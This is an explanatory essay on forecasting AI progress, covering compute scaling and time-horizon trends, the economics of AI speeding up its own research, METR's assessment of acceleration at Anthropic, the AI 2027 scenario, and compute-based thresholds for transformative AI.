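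To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods. A plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after a correction for models with too little training text for their size. The slope gives a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. This is modest support, because they tested only two families and inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores.

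The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

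The slope also flattens a little among the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays are much longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% comes seven years late instead of two.

### What the model rules out

The only input to the second equation is experiment compute, not the number of researchers, human or AI. It therefore implies that adding a million AI researchers without more chips would not speed up progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim the model is accurate only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

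They also added human researchers to the model. If labour accounts for two thirds of the research input and staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour is the harder case for the model because it could grow much faster than human staff, which grows slowly.

Time horizons have already grown faster than the model predicted. At one doubling every seven months from GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in late 2027 or early 2028. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached it in September 2026, although that figure comes from a second-hand report. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, in February 2026, was also well ahead of the trend. Nothing suggests that growth in training compute sped up nearly as much, so the ratio between the two growth rates probably did not stay fixed.

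### Ord's forecast

Toby Ord, who doubts the efficiency of scaling because of its diminishing returns, said in 2026 that he expected only a little slowing that year but "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

His main reason is that developers are running out of room to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. He thought they could increase its compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a much larger run. He suggested that scaling might then matter about half as much as before, though he did not mean this as a constant factor. He also allowed that a new idea might give developers something else to scale.

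He also thinks benchmarks have become less representative. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and companies train hardest on the tasks they care about. Time horizons may keep rising partly because developers spend more on inference, which the usual graph leaves out.

If Benjamin Todd is right that reinforcement learning already takes most training compute, developers have used up the first of Ord's tenfold increases, and 2027 is a fair test of Ord's forecast. The capability index shows no apparent start of a slowdown up to November 2026, but Ord had not predicted much of one by then.

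### How the feedback loop works

AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at the companies that build them. If they help researchers find better methods, the next models will be better and will help more.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that AI could dramatically change the pace of research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. AI labour adds little while it is a small part of the total, but once it rivals human labour, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI labour does.

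Growth could then become hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate itself rises with the level of capability. In theory, such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that in finite systems some friction normally bends the curve into an S long before that, but nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

A feedback loop does not have to cause runaway progress. Engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades without it. Suppose an improvement in methods makes research productive enough to yield a second improvement half as large, and each later improvement also yields one half its size. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2, so the loop doubles the original gain and then stops. If each improvement instead yields one larger than itself, the total has no limit.

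*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the corresponding ratio a reproduction number and sets the threshold at 1. Progress can be very fast below the threshold if research is productive for other reasons. A system can also cross the threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), break the ratio into three factors. AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

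return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to methods > 1

- The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Diminishing returns lower it. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of research to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is the least certain of the three.
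- The response of capability to methods is how many ECI points better methods add. On their estimate, tripling efficiency adds about seven.

Those seven points have to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is roughly 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

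Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives a productivity gain of about 9% per point, the best available figure. They conclude that the feedback loop from AI speeding up AI research is not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger.

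They think fourfold is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times, which would mean less than 3% per point. The threshold is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch's Anson Ho has guessed, and research inputs still triple, the return to research doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%. The staff's figure would then be above the threshold and Redwood's still below it. Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

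### Experiments and other bottlenecks

The second factor depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments. If research labour counts for two thirds of the input and experiment compute for one third, doubling the labour with the same chips raises research effort by about 60%. If every idea needs its own experiment, doubling the labour doesn't raise research effort at all once the chips are fully used. Economists have tried to measure which case is closer to reality, but the results are inconclusive.

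AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already reach 50% of the hardware's peak speed, AI can at most double their speed. Progress could speed up while AI works on such problems, then slow when the remaining work is in areas where AI helps less, such as choosing a new architecture.

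METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model provides some evidence of this. The agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily, and each could spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder. They found improvements early, but their gains roughly levelled off after the first few thousand dollars, much sooner than gains from human work. Agents seem to find the easy improvements and then struggle with the harder ones.

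Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks many easy improvements remain. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to major proofs in about three years by applying great persistence to problems within reach. The same article summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Both could be right, since abundant cheap AI labour might quickly make the easy improvements and leave the harder ones as expensive as ever.

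A shortage of compute might also change which methods researchers look for. Past methods may have worked best in large training runs because developers expected their runs to grow. An AI researcher with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The companies' own figures mostly show how much their staff use AI. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. "Led" still meant work under human supervision, and the company recorded no tasks that AI completed with full autonomy.

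According to Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides a better sign by comparing research decisions. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choice of what to do next beat the human researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

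OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Researchers do find the agents useful, since Willison (2026) reads from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $50 in April to $600 in late August.

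Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* draws a sceptical conclusion from the same report and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. OpenAI's agents finished 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help. Their 80% horizon on real research tasks was about 15 minutes, with no clear improvement by July. Benchmarks suggested a horizon of about four hours for OpenAI's best model that month, 16 times as long.

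His comparison is a good reason to distrust benchmark horizons as a measure of autonomous research, but two things weaken the larger conclusion. First, OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so the flat stretch may have ended. Second, AI can speed up research without working alone.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's capability index has been rising almost twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The assessment drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews.

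Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, but its estimates of the speedup were rising. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 times in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's central estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

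METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

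The main result is also uncertain, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4 times. Part of the acceleration may be an artefact of Anthropic catching up on benchmarks that its rivals had trained for earlier.

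Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

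The pace of progress can double even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast. In the simple sum of repeated improvements, a loop with about 40% of the strength needed to sustain itself would produce that speedup. It would therefore have to become two and a half times stronger to sustain itself, well below Naam's figure of five to ten times. This assumes that the pace has settled, but it may still be rising. METR saw no major bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

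### Setting one force against the other

Suppose compute growth halves while research productivity doubles. Compute would then double each year instead of quadrupling, because growth that used to take one year would take two. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a wide interval of 2 to 37. Their slope of 0.45 can then be used to convert effective compute into time horizons.

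| Case | Compute, growth per year | Methods, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Hundredfold turns in five years | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trends continue | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 2.9 | 7 months |
| Compute growth halves, and slows methods too | 2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 14 months |
| The same, but research productivity doubles | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 2.1 | 9 months |
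| Productivity doubles, and methods need no extra experiment compute | 2 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 3.5 | 6 months |

In the third case, AI makes up for the lost progress in methods but not for the smaller training runs, so five years bring two turns instead of nearly three. Research productivity would have to rise about threefold to fully restore the old pace. In the fourth case, progress is faster than before despite the slowdown in compute. These two cases differ only in how much experiments matter, a question economists have not yet answered.

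The table also assumes that the higher productivity keeps methods growing twice as fast for five years. A single jump in productivity would not sustain that pace, because ideas would become harder to find. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the pace would drift back within a year or two towards the rate that experiment compute supports. A feedback loop at half its critical strength could sustain the doubling, because it would keep doubling whatever growth the other inputs supplied. But if growth in chips and staff halved again, the pace of progress would halve too. Progress would stop depending on compute growth only if the loop were above its critical strength.

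## How far ahead can AI trends be extrapolated?

The further ahead a forecast extends, the more it depends on the assumed growth rate. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a good example because researchers have fitted several rates to it. The table applies four of them to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year in the table is 2,000 hours.

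| Models included | Horizon doubles every | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times | Mid-2030 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16,000 times | Late 2028 |
| From 2024, as of July 2025 | 4 months | 8 times | 33,000 times | Mid-2028 |
| From 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.5 million times | Late 2027 |

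The fastest rate gives about five times as much growth as the slowest after one year, and nearly 4,000 times as much after five. The horizon in February 2031 would be a little over two working years at the slowest rate and about 9,000 working years at the fastest. Even METR's rounding of 196 days to "seven months" lowers the growth over five years from 640 times to 380.

The assumed growth rate affects the forecast date of a milestone much less than it affects the forecast time horizon in a given year. Under all four rates, AI reaches a horizon of one working year between late 2027 and mid-2030, because halving the doubling time only halves the wait. A forecaster can therefore know roughly when AI will pass a milestone while having almost no idea what it will be able to do in a particular year.

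The longest extrapolated time horizons may be meaningless. METR doesn't count a task as long if it splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. It is hard to think of a task that would take one person 9,000 years and that a team could not divide.

### Why one chart gives several rates

The rates differ partly because they are measured from different years. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted the seven-month rate to models from 2019 onwards, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, the year reasoning models appeared. Forecasters who use the rate since 2024 assume that reinforcement learning, or something equally productive, will keep producing gains at the same pace, while those who use the longer trend assume that the recent burst is temporary.

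The burst has lasted for months. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. Doubling every seven months would give 2.4-fold growth over that period, and doubling every four months would give 4.8-fold growth. The author also thought that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

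The forecast also depends on the choice of test tasks. When METR introduced its larger suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth forecast over five years from about 110,000-fold to 1.5 million-fold. The models themselves had not changed, although METR also used somewhat fewer of them in the new fit.

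METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023. Over five years, that range would mean growth of between 2,600 and 138,000 times. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The trend is therefore probably a little slower than the January figures suggest.

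The time-horizon scale may exaggerate the acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 models without assuming that every doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

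Most of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes was in that easy stretch, so a trend that starts in 2023 may look too steep. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Lee warned in April that the acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. If Opus 4.6's horizon were only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time since o1 would still be 4.8 months, well below seven months.

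Other tests give similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a separate benchmark, found a doubling time of 4.8 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. It put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, so the two sets of estimates differ much more in level than in growth rate. The best-supported doubling time for the past three years is about four or five months.

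### Which curve?

A forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

For the same reason, a ceiling could not be detected in METR's data until models were close to it. On a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. If the horizon could never exceed 120 hours, ten times that of Opus 4.6, growth would have slowed by only 10% by the time Opus 4.6 appeared, and a four-month doubling time would have lengthened to about four and a half months. METR's intervals are too wide for anyone to have noticed that change.

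### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) compares the scenario with METR's review of Anthropic. It calculates from the review that AI has sped up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. If METR is right, the real world is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

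That result supports the scenario but counts against the group's forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 below 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. (At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.) The group had therefore moved its forecasts later than the scenario's dates, then moved them earlier again. All of its members now expect such a system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

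They reached that forecast in several ways.

| What the forecasters extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The extra research speedup from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
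| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. The group names METR's report as the biggest influence on its forecast, and much of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic's figures. The gains that staff report can also change quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff reported a twelvefold gain for the latest internal model, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

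The scenario would also look less accurate at the low end of the range in METR's report, an overall speedup of 1.3 times. If AI still accounted for 80% of the speedup, its contribution would be about 1.2 times, not 1.7.

Naam rates *AI 2027* much lower. He compares it with real research inside OpenAI, where the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the scenario or under METR's trend. He thinks the gap is widening, but he also finds some of the forecasters' predictions strikingly accurate.

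OpenAI's data suggest that the disagreement is partly about reliability. While its agents' success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's curve through the two figures for each month gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
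|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points per curve are weak evidence, and the 80% horizons are far outside the range of the data. Still, the 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's benchmark would predict, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents improved more at long tasks they used to fail than at doing short ones reliably. METR's own 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the difference here may come from the messiness of real work. A company that wants to replace a researcher probably needs the higher reliability.

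### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, produced what was for years the best-known compute-based forecast. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, so people call these estimates "biological anchors". She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute as hardware got cheaper, budgets grew and methods improved. Her central estimate was a date in the 2050s.

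Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check that date yet, but the forecast's inputs can be checked. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one participant said nearly all of them had held up, but that Cotra had set algorithmic progress much too low. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, and she rounded its estimate down. The participant thought the forecast would still have been far too late if she had rounded up.

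Such an error can change a forecast by a decade. Suppose a transformative model needs a million times the effective compute that developers can afford now, spending stays flat, and hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year. If better methods halve the compute needed every two years, the wait is 20 years. If they halve it every eight months, the wait is ten years.

Another participant suspected that social pressure had shaped the result. When Cotra later moved her date forward, she made about five changes to the model, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date, and a forecaster who found that date embarrassing had plenty of ways to avoid it. The participant admitted that no one can prove or disprove this. But the same concern applies to any model with many uncertain inputs, including those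 that predict 2027 now that early dates have become respectable.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also called for much more and much better evidence. The article reports that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

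### Surveys and forecasting sites

Surveys and forecasting sites have moved in the same direction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) The review reports that in a large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI fell from 50 years to five, counted from 2025, even for definitions that include robotics.

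Forecasts depend as much on how the milestone is defined as on the evidence. Respondents in the same survey expected full automation of labour 69 years after machines that can do every task better than people, although the two milestones sound nearly identical. Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can shift an answer by 10 to 15 years.

They note that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later, as the AI Futures Project did, but find the general shift more convincing because independent methods agree. The methods are less independent than that implies, because survey respondents and people who bet on forecasting sites read the same charts, and most models based on compute use the same few estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress.

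A better reason to take the shift seriously is that forecasters have revised in one direction for years. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be about as surprised by slow progress as by fast progress, so revisions should go both ways over time. The one-way revisions suggest that forecasters were too slow to respond to the evidence. They may have corrected this by now, or even overcorrected, but it is hard to tell because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has few forecasts with known outcomes and so no good way to measure anyone's accuracy.

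### The case for extrapolating

People who forecast that a trend will continue have a better record than people who forecast that it is about to stop. Gary Marcus said deep learning was hitting a wall in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and the press reported that progress was stalling in November 2024, shortly before METR's time horizon grew 18-fold in fourteen months. Participants in the Astral Codex Ten discussion made the same argument using Moore's law, economic growth and solar power. All trends end, but sceptics have to say when this one will, and the dates they have given so far have been wrong.

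Moore's law is the most famous example. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recalls that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw the number of components on a chip doubling roughly every year, and that his law held for more than 50 years. But in 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. Over a decade, doubling every year gives growth of about 1,000 times, while doubling every two years gives only 32. Someone extrapolating from the original rate in 1965 would have been right that the number would keep growing for half a century, but would soon have greatly overestimated it.

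A trend can also continue after its original cause fades. Chipmakers replaced one manufacturing technique with another, and AI developers turned to reinforcement learning when bigger pretraining runs became less attractive. Expectations help keep such trends going, because companies spend to meet them. The Indian Express describes AI companies competing for the best time horizon, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres in the hope that the curve will keep rising.

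One participant on Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at about two-thirds, assuming progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it, or faster. But a financial crash or a basic flaw in current methods could delay AGI by decades, and it can't arrive decades early because the trend already puts it so close. The most likely year can therefore be quite early even if there is a large chance that AGI arrives much later.

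### The case against

The factors driving the current trend can't keep growing indefinitely, and some are close to their limits. Reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the total training budget for much longer, and spending on compute is likely to slow around 2028 to 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first. A forecast for 2027 assumes only that developers carry out plans they have already made and paid for. For the trend to continue to 2031, developers would have to find new drivers, or AI research would have to speed itself up enough to replace the old ones, and METR's chart has no data on either possibility.

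The trend also covers only what researchers can measure. Witkin objects that METR's automatic scoring excludes most open-ended work, and that its tasks don't require agents to cooperate or compete with others and rarely require them to economise on anything. The science, mathematics and programming tests that show similar growth also have checkable answers, so they provide no evidence about other kinds of work. Newsroom America says the central question about METR's November results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to score, such as choosing a research direction.

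Competition between developers could make this problem worse, because scores on a test that companies train for can keep rising after they stop reflecting general ability. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the tests, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update says that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

Extrapolation therefore works best over a year or two. Over one year, the fitted rates give growth of between 3 and 17 times, a wide range but still useful for planning. Over five years, error in the rate and the chance that the rate will change outweigh everything else.

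Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures and watching for specific events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider the longer timelines. If GPT-6 Astra really had a horizon of one working week in September 2026 and the horizon doubles every four months, a model should reach two weeks by January 2027 and a month by May. Those would still be 50% horizons on METR's tidy tasks, but readers can check these predictions soon.

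## Would two or three more turns be transformative?

Schmidt forecast how many times more capable AI would become but gave no threshold for transforming society, so even a correct forecast wouldn't show whether society would change. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed a threshold in May 2023. He estimated that transformative AI would require a training run of about 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

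In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he also defined AI as becoming transformative in the first year that meets any one of three conditions: world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, world energy use does the same, or fewer than a billion people remain alive. The energy condition covers a transformation that economic statistics miss, and the population condition covers a catastrophe. World output normally grows about 3% a year, so the first condition requires roughly ten times the usual growth.

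### Reading a threshold off the scaling laws

Barnett called his method the Direct Approach because it starts from the scaling laws, unlike the older biological anchors method. The Direct Approach assumes that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. For example, if a judge can't distinguish a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the model must be able to do mathematics, because incompetence would show in the papers.

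The scaling law comes in through the reducible loss, which also measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. The evidence adds up, so

tokens a human judge needs = slowdown × ln(odds) / reducible loss

The published Chinchilla equation gives a reducible loss of 0.14 nats at GPT-4's training compute. At that loss, an ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 that the verdict is right would need about 33 tokens. The slowdown is how many times more text a human needs than an ideal judge. The median estimate in an internal Epoch AI poll was 53, so a person would need about 1,750 tokens, or 1,300 words.

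Epoch used the scientific paper to estimate how long a model's work must stay indistinguishable from a human's to be transformative, because cheap automated science would probably speed up economic growth a great deal. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens, and the poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge, or 400 for an ideal one. For an ideal judge to need 400 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.012 nats. Under the published equation, that takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP, close to Barnett's figure. The later fit of the same data gives 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times less.

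The method is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the required length halves the permitted loss, which takes about 90 times the compute, or nearly a full turn of the crank. The interval for length alone therefore corresponds to a range of 13 orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch considers the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input, since nobody had good data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's text. Barnett's standard deviation is a personal judgement and is much smaller than these guesses imply.

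Barnett regards the result as a soft upper bound, because developers might find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people, possibly reinforcement learning. He was fairly confident that fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with 2022 algorithms, after allowing for scientific text being harder to learn than web pages. Epoch shifted its distribution downwards, using a rule that would turn an estimate of 10³² into 10³⁰.

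But the bound may also be too low. A scientific paper is a short record of months of work. A judge who sees only the text can't tell whether anyone ran the experiments it describes, so a model could write a convincing paper long before it could do the research.

### How many turns is that?

Barnett's estimate of 10³² FLOP is five million times GPT-4's training compute, or 3.3 turns. He held algorithms fixed at their 2023 level, so both better algorithms and more hardware count towards these turns. The table represents his estimate as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

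| Turns from GPT-4 | Effective compute (FLOP) | Chance that this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 6% |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 18% |
| 3 | 2 × 10³¹ | 41% |
| 4 | 2 × 10³³ | 67% |
| 5 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 86% |

Schmidt was counting from November 2024. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it had already reached about 60 times GPT-4's level by then. By Barnett's numbers, two more turns from that point would have a 38% chance of being enough for transformative AI, and three would have a 64% chance. If the turns Schmidt forecast arrive, the odds of transformation are therefore roughly even.

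At the same growth rate, effective compute reaches two turns beyond GPT-4 in late 2026 and 10³² FLOP in mid-2029. World output has not jumped by 30%, but Barnett's definition allows a year between the training run and the transformation, so it is too early to rule out a threshold at two turns.

Epoch's simple model, which extrapolates spending, hardware and methods, gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Barnett himself gave 18%, with a median date of 2045, after allowing for regulation, other delays and the possibility that the framework is wrong.

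Even with the right software, developers would need enough chips to run it. In 2023 Barnett estimated that all the AI hardware in the world could perform at most 10²² operations a second. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵, the median of one estimate, that hardware could support at most 10 million AI workers as efficient as people. The human workforce is about 3 billion. By his conversion, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could support 80 million such workers. The supply of chips is growing fast, but a model could pass the training threshold some years before there were enough chips to run the copies needed to replace most labour.

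### Is automating AI research enough?

People who expect AI to speed up its own development set a lower threshold, the automation of AI research, because that research could produce systems that learn to do everything else. In an economic model by Tom Davidson, which Barnett cites, full automation arrives around 2040 if partial automation speeds up progress, and in 2053 if it does not.

Barnett accepts that AI will speed up research, but doubts that one system could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because progress depends heavily on compute and a new system would not control the chip industry. His argument is mainly against the possibility of a sudden takeover by one developer's system. AI could still bring about the transformation sooner by speeding up progress across many companies.

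OpenAI has formal thresholds for AI self-improvement. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", required full automation of AI research or a comparable speedup. A model can therefore reach "High" while people still do the work that limits progress.

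A single label also doesn't show which parts of research AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading developer into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Repeating the ratings would show whether automation of the hardest tasks is advancing or the average is rising because the easy ones are almost fully automated.

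### The case that scale alone will fall short

Ilya Sutskever doubts that even another full turn would transform AI. In his November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he asked whether people believed that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and answered, "I don't think that's true." He granted that the models would be different. But he thinks current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so they need far more examples and apply less of what they learn on one task to the next.

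Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks that models are an even more extreme case of the first. Developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which could explain why models do so well on tests but have much less effect on the economy.

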